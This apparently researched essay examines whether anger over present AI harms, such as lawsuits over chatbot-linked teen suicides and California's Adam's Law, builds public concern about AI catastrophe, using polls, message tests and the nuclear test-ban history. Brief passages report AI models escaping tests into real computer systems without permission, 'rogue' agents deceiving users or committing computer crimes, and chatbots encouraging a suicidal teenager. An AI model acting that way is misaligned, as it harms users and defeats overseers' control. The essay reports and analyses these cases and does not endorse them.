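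OpenAI proposed a rival ballot measure that mostly repeated existing law. Both measures were written so that whichever got more votes would win. In January 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to CalMatters (2026). It would have required companies to estimate users' ages and undergo independent safety audits, and it would have banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. However, the merged version dropped families' right to sue under it and left enforcement to the state attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

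This angered other child-safety groups. Two warned lawmakers that the measure defined the "severe harms" it covered so narrowly that it could shield companies from liability for damage to children's mental health. They also objected that if voters approved it, legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change it. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that Common Sense Media, when asked, didn't address these points directly but repeated that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind. In March more than two dozen organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that a company shouldn't write the rules for a product that families blamed for deaths.

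The critics had a strong argument about the right to sue. The Raines' lawsuit made their accusations public and could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, while an attorney general can choose not to bring a case. A ballot measure that used children's deaths to win votes but weakened their parents' position in court would have been a bad deal for those parents.

State legislators then passed their own bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The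 law also requires independent audits and lets families sue over certain violations, such as failing to notify parents.

Maria Raine, who had testified in favor of tougher rules, held a photograph of her son at the signing event. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-authored the bill, had called Adam's death "not an edge case" but "a warning" (Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026)). The Raines gave the bill its name and much of its publicity. It's less clear that they changed many votes, because the bill passed by 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, had OpenAI's support, and reused parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Legislators were also moving to regulate social media then. Weeks earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed features to addict children, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at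 protecting kids* (2026).

Legislators elsewhere have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against "moral panic" and argues that age checks and blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools without protecting them much. The concern is fair, because a terrible story doesn't show which rule would have prevented the harm. Companies have also learned to shape these bills instead of just opposing them. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that they are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

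### Why some victims became public faces

Adam's and Sewell's stories were politically powerful for several shared reasons. They were children, so few people blamed them, much as few people blamed Ryan White for having AIDS. Each left a written record of conversations with one company's product and had parents willing to speak publicly.

Legislators have done less in response to the deaths of adults in similar circumstances. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports that Austin Gordon died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and that his former partner wants everyone to know what happened. The time limits and parental alerts in Adam's Law wouldn't have applied to him.

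In 2023, when Elliston Berry was 14, a classmate at her Texas high school used AI to make realistic fake nude pictures of her, known as deepfakes. She and her mother lobbied Congress and helped win the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Berry was young and blameless, and few legislators wanted to vote against what she asked for. Many other targets stay silent because speaking out could lead more people to look for the pictures.

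People wrongly flagged by automated systems often have to clear their own names before they can campaign. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it used an algorithm to choose whom to check. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. These victims can have a large effect, but people tend to blame the police or the tax office more than the software.

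Workers displaced by AI are probably the hardest victims to make the public faces of a campaign. A company that lays people off rarely says which of them it replaced with AI, so most are closer to statistical victims, like the people killed by the extra heat of a warmer climate. But workers can organize before they lose anything. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won contractual limits on studios' use of AI, without needing to point to a writer AI had already replaced.

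### What the families are asking for

The demands Axios quotes from the April letter are all about protecting children, and none of them would do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. A company could obey the GUARD Act, by keeping every minor away from its chatbots, and still train a system that nobody could control.

Some of the families' aims overlap with those of people who warn about catastrophe. The Raines' lawyer wants to prove that OpenAI and Altman rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race", which is close to what campaigners on catastrophic risk say about AI companies' more powerful systems. The parents who protested in December were defending states' power to regulate AI, which covers catastrophic risks as well as chatbots. Encode AI, a group that has also worked on laws about catastrophic risk, was among those that asked OpenAI to withdraw its ballot measure, according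 to Decrypt.

Adam's Law also relies on independent audits, which many people worried about catastrophe want for the most capable models. But an auditor who checks whether a chatbot alerts parents won't necessarily learn whether a model could escape its developers' control. California dealt with wider risks in separate bills on independent evaluation of AI models' safety, which Newsom signed the day before Adam's Law. Anthropic supported those bills, and none is named after a victim.

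State attorneys general have gone furthest in combining the two kinds of danger. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they allegedly harmed children and other users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits also cover "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and that Iowa made a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The complaints still concern existing systems, but an agent that acts against its user's wishes is much closer to what people fear in a catastrophe than a chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair.

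The attorneys general made that connection, and the parents may not share it. What the parents want is a separate question from whether anger about chatbots makes the public more worried about catastrophe. Someone campaigning against extinction who asks Garcia or the Raines to appear at a rally would be asking them to let their child's death be used for a different cause, and should tell them so plainly.

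## Does anger about present harm carry over to catastrophe?

Legislators have listened to grieving parents, but campaigners against an AI catastrophe have no victims to point to. They would need victims much less if anger about chatbots also made people worry about losing control of AI. Carry-over means that hearing about one AI risk changes concern about another. Some people who want stronger AI laws are counting on something like it, but there is very little evidence that it happens.

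### From one death to a safer industry

Their hope rests on a bridge argument, which starts from a present-day AI harm and ends with a lower risk of catastrophe. It has four steps, and each could fail:

1. A death or injury makes people pay more attention to AI. They might pay attention only to teenagers and chatbots, or lose interest when the news moves on.
2. People who are paying attention want the government to regulate AI companies. Some will blame the parents or one bad product instead.
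3. Legislators pass rules, and public distrust makes it harder for companies to block them. But companies may still help to write the rules, as OpenAI tried to do with its ballot measure in California.
4. The rules make a catastrophe less likely. This is the weakest step, because a law about children's chatbots may not affect how companies train more powerful systems.

Carry-over would help most with the fourth step, since people who feared a catastrophe would demand rules that dealt with it. But the argument can work without it. A voter could support independent testing of AI models only because of what happened to Adam Raine, and the testers might then catch a model that could escape its developers' control.

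Trippenbach and colleagues, who defend a version of the bridge argument, offer some evidence for the first two steps. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite well-publicized expert warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were covering suicides linked to chatbots.

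The timing suggests a connection, but other events that month may also have affected searches. Technology investors launched a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, and American students returned to school, where some may have researched the topic for essays. Some people who search for "AI regulation" may also want less regulation rather than more.

### Jobs and children beat extinction

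Trippenbach and colleagues also studied which warnings about AI appeal to people most. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a nonprofit that tries to engage the public on AI risk), the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

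Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often scored about zero.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

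Forced choices are useful because people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, but they reveal only relative appeal. Someone who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to pick the least compelling in each set of four, so extinction could rank last and still move people. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't count any signatures or calls. They also didn't check whether a message about children changed anyone's view of extinction, so the test provides no evidence about carry-over.

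Some of the results also complicate the idea that campaigners need a victim. Jobs ranked first among the themes, although workers displaced by AI are rarely identified victims. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the problem to politics. One message, in the voice of a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, even though an attack with an AI-designed virus could be an AI catastrophe too. Perhaps the unfamiliar way the disaster would happen puts people off more than its size, but three messages per theme are too few to tell.

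The researchers weren't neutral, since the Seismic Foundation wants to mobilize the public and its earlier survey had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. The test took place two months after the Raines sued OpenAI and almost a year before the warnings of September 2026 put extinction in the news, so the ranking may have changed since.

Extinction also ranked last in a British trial with a better design. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran it after complaining in its funding request that there was "virtually no empirical research" on mobilizing people around AI governance (Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*). The randomized trial, published in March 2026, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to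 relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The trial is better evidence about which harms get people to act, but it doesn't show whether someone who signs because of a data center's water use later worries about extinction.

### An experiment in the opposite direction

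*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest study of how one AI risk affects concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from existing problems. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its current effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

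The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, while they remained just as concerned about present harms. Even after reading those headlines, people were much more worried about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, praised the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had also worried that groups concerned with extinction would weaken groups concerned with present harms when both lobbied, but he no longer thought that had happened.

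But the bridge argument needs evidence that hearing about present harms raises concern about catastrophe. Finding that catastrophe headlines don't reduce concern about present harms doesn't show that concern carries over in either direction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did include people who read about present harms, as a test of carry-over would need to, but their main findings are about the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

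Tabi Ward and colleagues' experiment with vivid stories comes a little closer to answering this question. Most of their stories described present harms, and readers became more concerned about AI risks in general. But they may have been thinking only of the harm in the story.

A direct test would be fairly cheap, but apparently no one has published one. Researchers could have one group read about a family suing over a chatbot and another read something unrelated, then ask both groups about loss of control of AI and about a bill to test powerful models. They would need about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, and they should ask again a month later.

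Anger about present harm could either raise or lower concern about catastrophe. Distrust could easily spread from one product to a company's other plans. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. But a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager terrible advice may strike people as a badly made product. Someone who concludes that AI companies are incompetent might find it harder to believe that the same companies are about to build something that could overpower humanity.

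### What fallout did for the test ban

Americans in the 1950s faced both a possible catastrophe, nuclear war, and a present harm, fallout from nuclear tests. The campaign against fallout is therefore a good historical test of the bridge argument.

Fallout had an identified victim early on. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how fear of fallout then spread to Americans' everyday food. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth much as it stores calcium, was showing up in wheat and milk.

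In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and collected about 300,000. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in teeth had risen in the early 1950s. The teeth came from particular children who were known to have been exposed, but nobody could say which of them, if any, would get cancer, so they were still only statistical victims of the disease.

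Campaigners used these children effectively in their appeals. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran an advertisement that showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a young girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the temporary halt in nuclear testing to continue.

John F. Kennedy talked about fallout in much the same way. During his presidential campaign, he conceded that the "individual tragedies" might be too few for statistics to measure, but said they "loom very large indeed in human and moral terms" (Kennedy, 1960, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils*). Three years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy said then that children with leukemia were "not a statistical issue"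 and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone (Kennedy, 1963, *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

Fallout was only one reason for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962, and the United States could detect tests above ground without sending inspectors, whom the Soviet Union would not accept. But public alarm about fallout clearly helped, so the first three steps of the bridge argument worked.

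The fourth mostly didn't. Kennedy admitted in the same speech that the treaty allowed underground tests and wouldn't reduce nuclear stockpiles. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period included almost three years without tests, but testing certainly didn't slow much. Both countries also kept building more advanced missiles. The physicist Bernard Feld later said that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

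Meanwhile the public lost interest. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

Boyer doesn't think psychic numbing fully explains this, because a permanent habit of mind can't explain why people were frightened in 1959 but not in 1965. He puts more weight on treaties that looked like progress, tests that people could no longer see, hopes for cheap nuclear power, and a nuclear strategy so technical that few citizens could follow it. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted and others had turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

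The treaty ended the harm people were already suffering without removing the danger of a catastrophe that had not yet happened. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If companies learned to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, many parents would reasonably feel that they had won and stop campaigning.

Boyer's account may be too gloomy about the movement as a whole. The sociologist David Meyer argues that campaigns against nuclear weapons helped restrain testing, some weapons systems and military spending, and supported later arms control agreements. Kennedy had called the test ban a first step, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. The ban also made the air cleaner, which was worthwhile even if the ban did nothing to prevent a war.

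Something like carry-over also happened in the nuclear movement. Peace Magazine says that in the late 1970s radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants renewed people's fear of nuclear weapons, and by 1980 American peace groups were uniting behind a freeze on them. But the Vietnam War had ended and the Cold War was getting worse, so nobody can tell how much the power plants contributed. Radiation also connects reactors with bombs much more obviously than anything connects a chatbot's bad advice with an AI system that escapes human control.

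### Objections from both sides

Critics of extinction warnings object to using people hurt by AI today to interest the public in a future catastrophe, because they think present harms are the real problem. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

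In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this criticism into claims that can be checked against evidence. One is that warnings about extinction attract investment by making AI sound powerful. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they argue that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation and that more investment wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms. Another is that the warnings let technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics, politicians and campaigners have given the same warnings. These are good answers, though one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

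California's experience also suggests that legislators can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and two weeks later he signed the chatbot law that Garcia had campaigned for. But anger about present harm can't explain much of the first law. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued Character.AI, the legislature had already passed a stronger bill on catastrophic risk, which Newsom vetoed.

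Some people who worry about extinction also object to using anger about present harms to build concern about catastrophe. They fear that legislators will pass an age limit for chatbots, announce that they have dealt with AI, and move on. Waging Nonviolence (2025) similarly says that earlier campaigns won local victories over specific harms but never formed a larger movement. As an example, it credits the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams with prompting San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. But San Francisco passed the ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested him, which shows that people can give a victim's story too much credit for a law.

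Others worry about honesty. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize people around everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for broader measures against AI risk. A group that cares about jobs can honestly campaign on them. But someone who joins to protect children and later discovers that the organizers mainly fear extinction could fairly feel tricked, and an AI company's lobbyists would readily point out the mismatch. A group can avoid this by stating both aims from the start, though it might lose some supporters.

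Another drawback of keeping quiet about extinction is that the public would hear the case for preventing it less often, and legislators would have less reason to write laws that deal with it. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, it was headlines about catastrophe that raised concern about catastrophe.

### Using a family's grief

Trippenbach and colleagues write that the idea of a child dying by suicide after talking to an AI "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They add that such stories can make people think these deaths are more common than they are, and recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". They call the deaths tragic, and nothing suggests they are insincere. But a bereaved parent who read those passages might feel that someone was testing their child's death as advertising.

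Families can have good reasons to join a broader campaign, and assuming they don't understand it would be condescending. Some may conclude that the company they are suing is also taking reckless risks with more powerful systems. But campaigners should get their consent for each particular use of their testimony, even when it is already public. Campaigners who want to use a mother's testimony in a video about extinction should show her the video first, let her change her mind, and claim no more about the cause of her child's death than the evidence supports.

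The people with AIDS who wrote the Denver manifesto demanded a share in decisions. An AI safety group that wants families' support could likewise offer them a say in its demands as well as a place on its stage. This would be somewhat risky, because the families might decide that extinction isn't their priority.

Detailed or sensational coverage of a suicide can also lead vulnerable people to imitate it, so the World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe the method. A campaign that repeats the most disturbing lines from a teenager's conversations to get attention could endanger other teenagers.

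### Where the two dangers share a cause

People who think anger about present harm carries over to catastrophe can reply that present harms and a possible catastrophe share some causes. One is unreliable control. Developers train a chatbot's behavior instead of writing out rules for every situation, and they can't be sure how it will act in conditions they didn't test. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The other is weak accountability, because a company under pressure from competitors largely decides for itself when a product is safe enough to release.

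This reply is fairly persuasive about accountability but less so about control, since a chatbot that agrees too readily with a desperate teenager isn't pursuing a goal of its own. Someone can accept everything the Raines allege and still doubt that AI could escape human control.

Even when two harms have the same cause, one solution won't necessarily fix both. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with making a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Burning less gasoline reduces both the fumes that hurt people now and the carbon dioxide that warms the planet. But a catalytic converter removes much of the harmful exhaust without reducing the carbon dioxide. Laws prompted by present AI harms can work either way:

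| Measure | Effect on harm to chatbot users | Effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks and time limits | Direct, for children | Almost none |
| Right to sue after an injury | Gives companies a reason to be careful | Limited, because no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Mandatory incident reports | Reveal patterns that one family can't see | Useful if they cover failures inside the company |
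| Independent audits | Check that safeguards work | Useful if auditors also test for loss of control |
| Government power to block a release | Could keep an unsafe product off the market | Possibly large, unless the danger arises before release |

Britain's experience with social media suggests that a law can grow beyond the harm that first won it support. Molly Russell died in 2017, at age 14, after seeing a lot of self-harm material online, and her father became a leading campaigner for regulation. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers far more than self-harm, and the regulator can expand its codes under the act. After people used the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images, the government moved in 2026 to bring more AI chatbots under the act. This is encouraging for the bridge argument, but the act still regulates what people see and share online, which is very different from regulating how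 companies train their most powerful models.

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have tried to address both present harm and catastrophe. Hawley chaired the September 2025 hearing at which Matthew Raine and Garcia testified. Less than two weeks later, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make companies submit their most advanced systems for government testing, including for loss of control, before releasing them. In October they introduced the GUARD Act on chatbots and minors. The two senators had already proposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, before any of the parents had gone public, so the timing of the testing bill is weak evidence that anger carried over. More likely, they distrusted AI companies from the start and the parents gave them a better chance of winning votes.

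A coalition could work the same way without its members changing their minds about which danger is worse. In Britain, the think tank IPPR describes a growing movement against AI that includes people protesting over extreme risks, copyright and children's safety. A novelist, a mother and someone who expects extinction could all support a bill requiring independent audits.

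## What people believed and did after the warnings of September 2026

The best-known victims in the debate about AI come from the families suing over chatbots, but one of the debate's biggest bursts of public attention followed a warning about harm that had not happened yet. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The following weeks are a rough test of whether people can become more worried about an AI catastrophe, and act on that worry, when nobody has been hurt.

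### An insider instead of a victim

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the reply more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had already made similar claims.

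The story grew for another week. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a commentary on the public's reaction, reports that Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at rural property. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon after called such fears a hoax.

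Coxon gave the public a person to associate with the warning, but he could testify only to what the builders of AI believe, and they could be wrong. He had at least given up money to speak. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he quit two months before his shares would have vested. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, and many people read his post as either a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear, weeks before it sold shares to the public. In a poll that month, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% called the warnings marketing, a suspicion that a mother describing her son's death would rarely face.

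The September polls aren't a clean test of how people respond to forecasts alone, because they may partly reflect events from that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that its models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission, PBS News reports. No one died in these incidents.

### How much of the concern was new

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from September 13 to 15. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% said this was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. People preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48% to 31%.

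Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents. Many of those concerned about survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than a system that escapes control. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

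AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

None of these figures shows by itself that the warnings changed anyone's mind. SmarterArticles writes that belief "rose on cue", but it cites no earlier poll that used *Politico*'s question. The closest one it mentions is an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so the difference between 53% and 63% could come entirely from the wording.

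Broader measures of concern were also high well before September. In an NBC News poll from early March, 46% of registered voters viewed AI negatively and 26% favorably, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, a share that had barely changed since March.

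Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth." In the first wave, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That November, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). By late 2024 it had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs reports, even though Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI a few weeks before. Concern began to rise again during 2025, according to YouGov, so the recovery started before the public had heard of Coxon.

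Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. With only two readings three years apart, we can't tell how much of the liberals' rise came in September. But later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that worry was growing, and that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in Britain too.

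Some of the split between the parties is older than Trump's dismissals. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The parties also still agree about a good deal. In *Politico*'s poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Republican and Democratic voters also held similar views on climate change in the 1990s, before a wide gap opened between them, so AI campaigners could lose Republican support if their cause comes to look like a liberal one.

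Concern probably rose in September from an already high level, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Pew recorded a clearer case of concern rising without a well-known victim. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the first widely reported lawsuit linking a chatbot to a suicide.

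### Where AI ranked when people voted

The midterm elections took place on November 3, eight weeks after Coxon's post. For much of the year, pollsters asked Americans what mattered to their vote, and AI's ranking depended heavily on how they posed the question.

Before the warnings, a survey for the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters, as described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and a Pew Research Center survey (2026) let voters answer in their own words. AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults after the warnings, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's October survey of registered voters, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Khatib's *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’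 Choices* (2026) gives the figure for the economy.

| Poll in 2026 | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Argument*, May 29–June 3 | Their top two issues | AI: 6% |
| Pew, July 6–12 | The one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss | AI: under 4% |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | Which issues were among the most important to their vote | AI: 35%; economy: 85% |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Which issues were extremely important to their vote | Data center construction: 30%; economy: 50% |

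The table's 6% and 35% can't be read as a rise because the questions are too different. AP-NORC let people name several issues. The shares for just five of them (the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI) add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three. Many people can name an issue in a poll like that without it deciding anyone's vote. "AI" can also mean jobs, electricity bills or children's chatbots, so fewer than 35% were probably thinking of a catastrophe.

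Before the warnings, few people named AI when they had to come up with issues themselves. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports a December 2025 survey in which people could name up to five problems the government should work on in the coming year, and AI wasn't in the top ten.

One question does allow a comparison from before the warnings to after them. *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that in late August, 47% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the cost of living would be the most important factor in their vote. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports 48% in the last days before the election, so concern about prices didn't fall after the warnings.

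Another result in Jain's poll is more awkward for campaigners. 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but 25% of voters thought so and didn't put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI that high. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to what people voted on. The claim in Jain's headline that they "don't care" goes too far, since a voter can put rent and health care first and still care about a third issue, though it's strange for extinction to come third.

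Voters can rank an issue highly even if it has no victims. In the AP's election-day poll, about three in ten voters named the state of democracy as the most important issue facing the country, behind only the economy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that clear majorities in both parties called the future of democracy very important to their vote. The loss of democracy is abstract, experts disagree about how likely it is, and much of the feared harm hasn't happened. But politicians talk about it constantly, and voters worried about it have an opponent on the ballot to vote against. The risk of an AI catastrophe had little of either in 2026.

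### A march of 300 and 41 ballot measures

On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which organized the march with Pull the Plug, called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last."

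In mid-October, SmarterArticles was still using the march, held six months before the warnings, as its measure of how few people had mobilized. The November protest outside Anthropic drew more than 100 people. It was in a different city and had a narrower purpose, so the two numbers don't show a decline, but they also give no sign that 150 million views led to large protests.

The warnings had more effect on people in power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence a few days before Coxon resigned, and they unveiled it on September 23. Sanders also arranged a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI. As with asteroids, a few officials were ready to act on expert testimony before any large movement demanded it.

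Voters did act against the AI industry that fall, but over its data centers. On November 3 they decided 41 local data center measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the industry on nearly every one. According to Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

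In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed building an AI data center in their community, almost exactly the share who were concerned about human survival. If attitudes alone were enough to produce action, both worries would have led to about the same amount. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address."

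The comparison makes the data center campaigns look slightly stronger than they were, because a voter already at the polls can oppose a data center by marking one more box, while marching through London takes most of a Saturday. Nobody offered voters a measure on extinction, and it might well have passed. Still, residents in many towns had evidently worked to get the 41 measures on the ballot.

They also had an easier story to tell. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes an advertisement in which Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, reminded voters that big companies had once exploited the area and "left us with their mess to clean up." People there didn't have to imagine that kind of harm. The worry also crossed party lines. In September, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before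 the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the past year.

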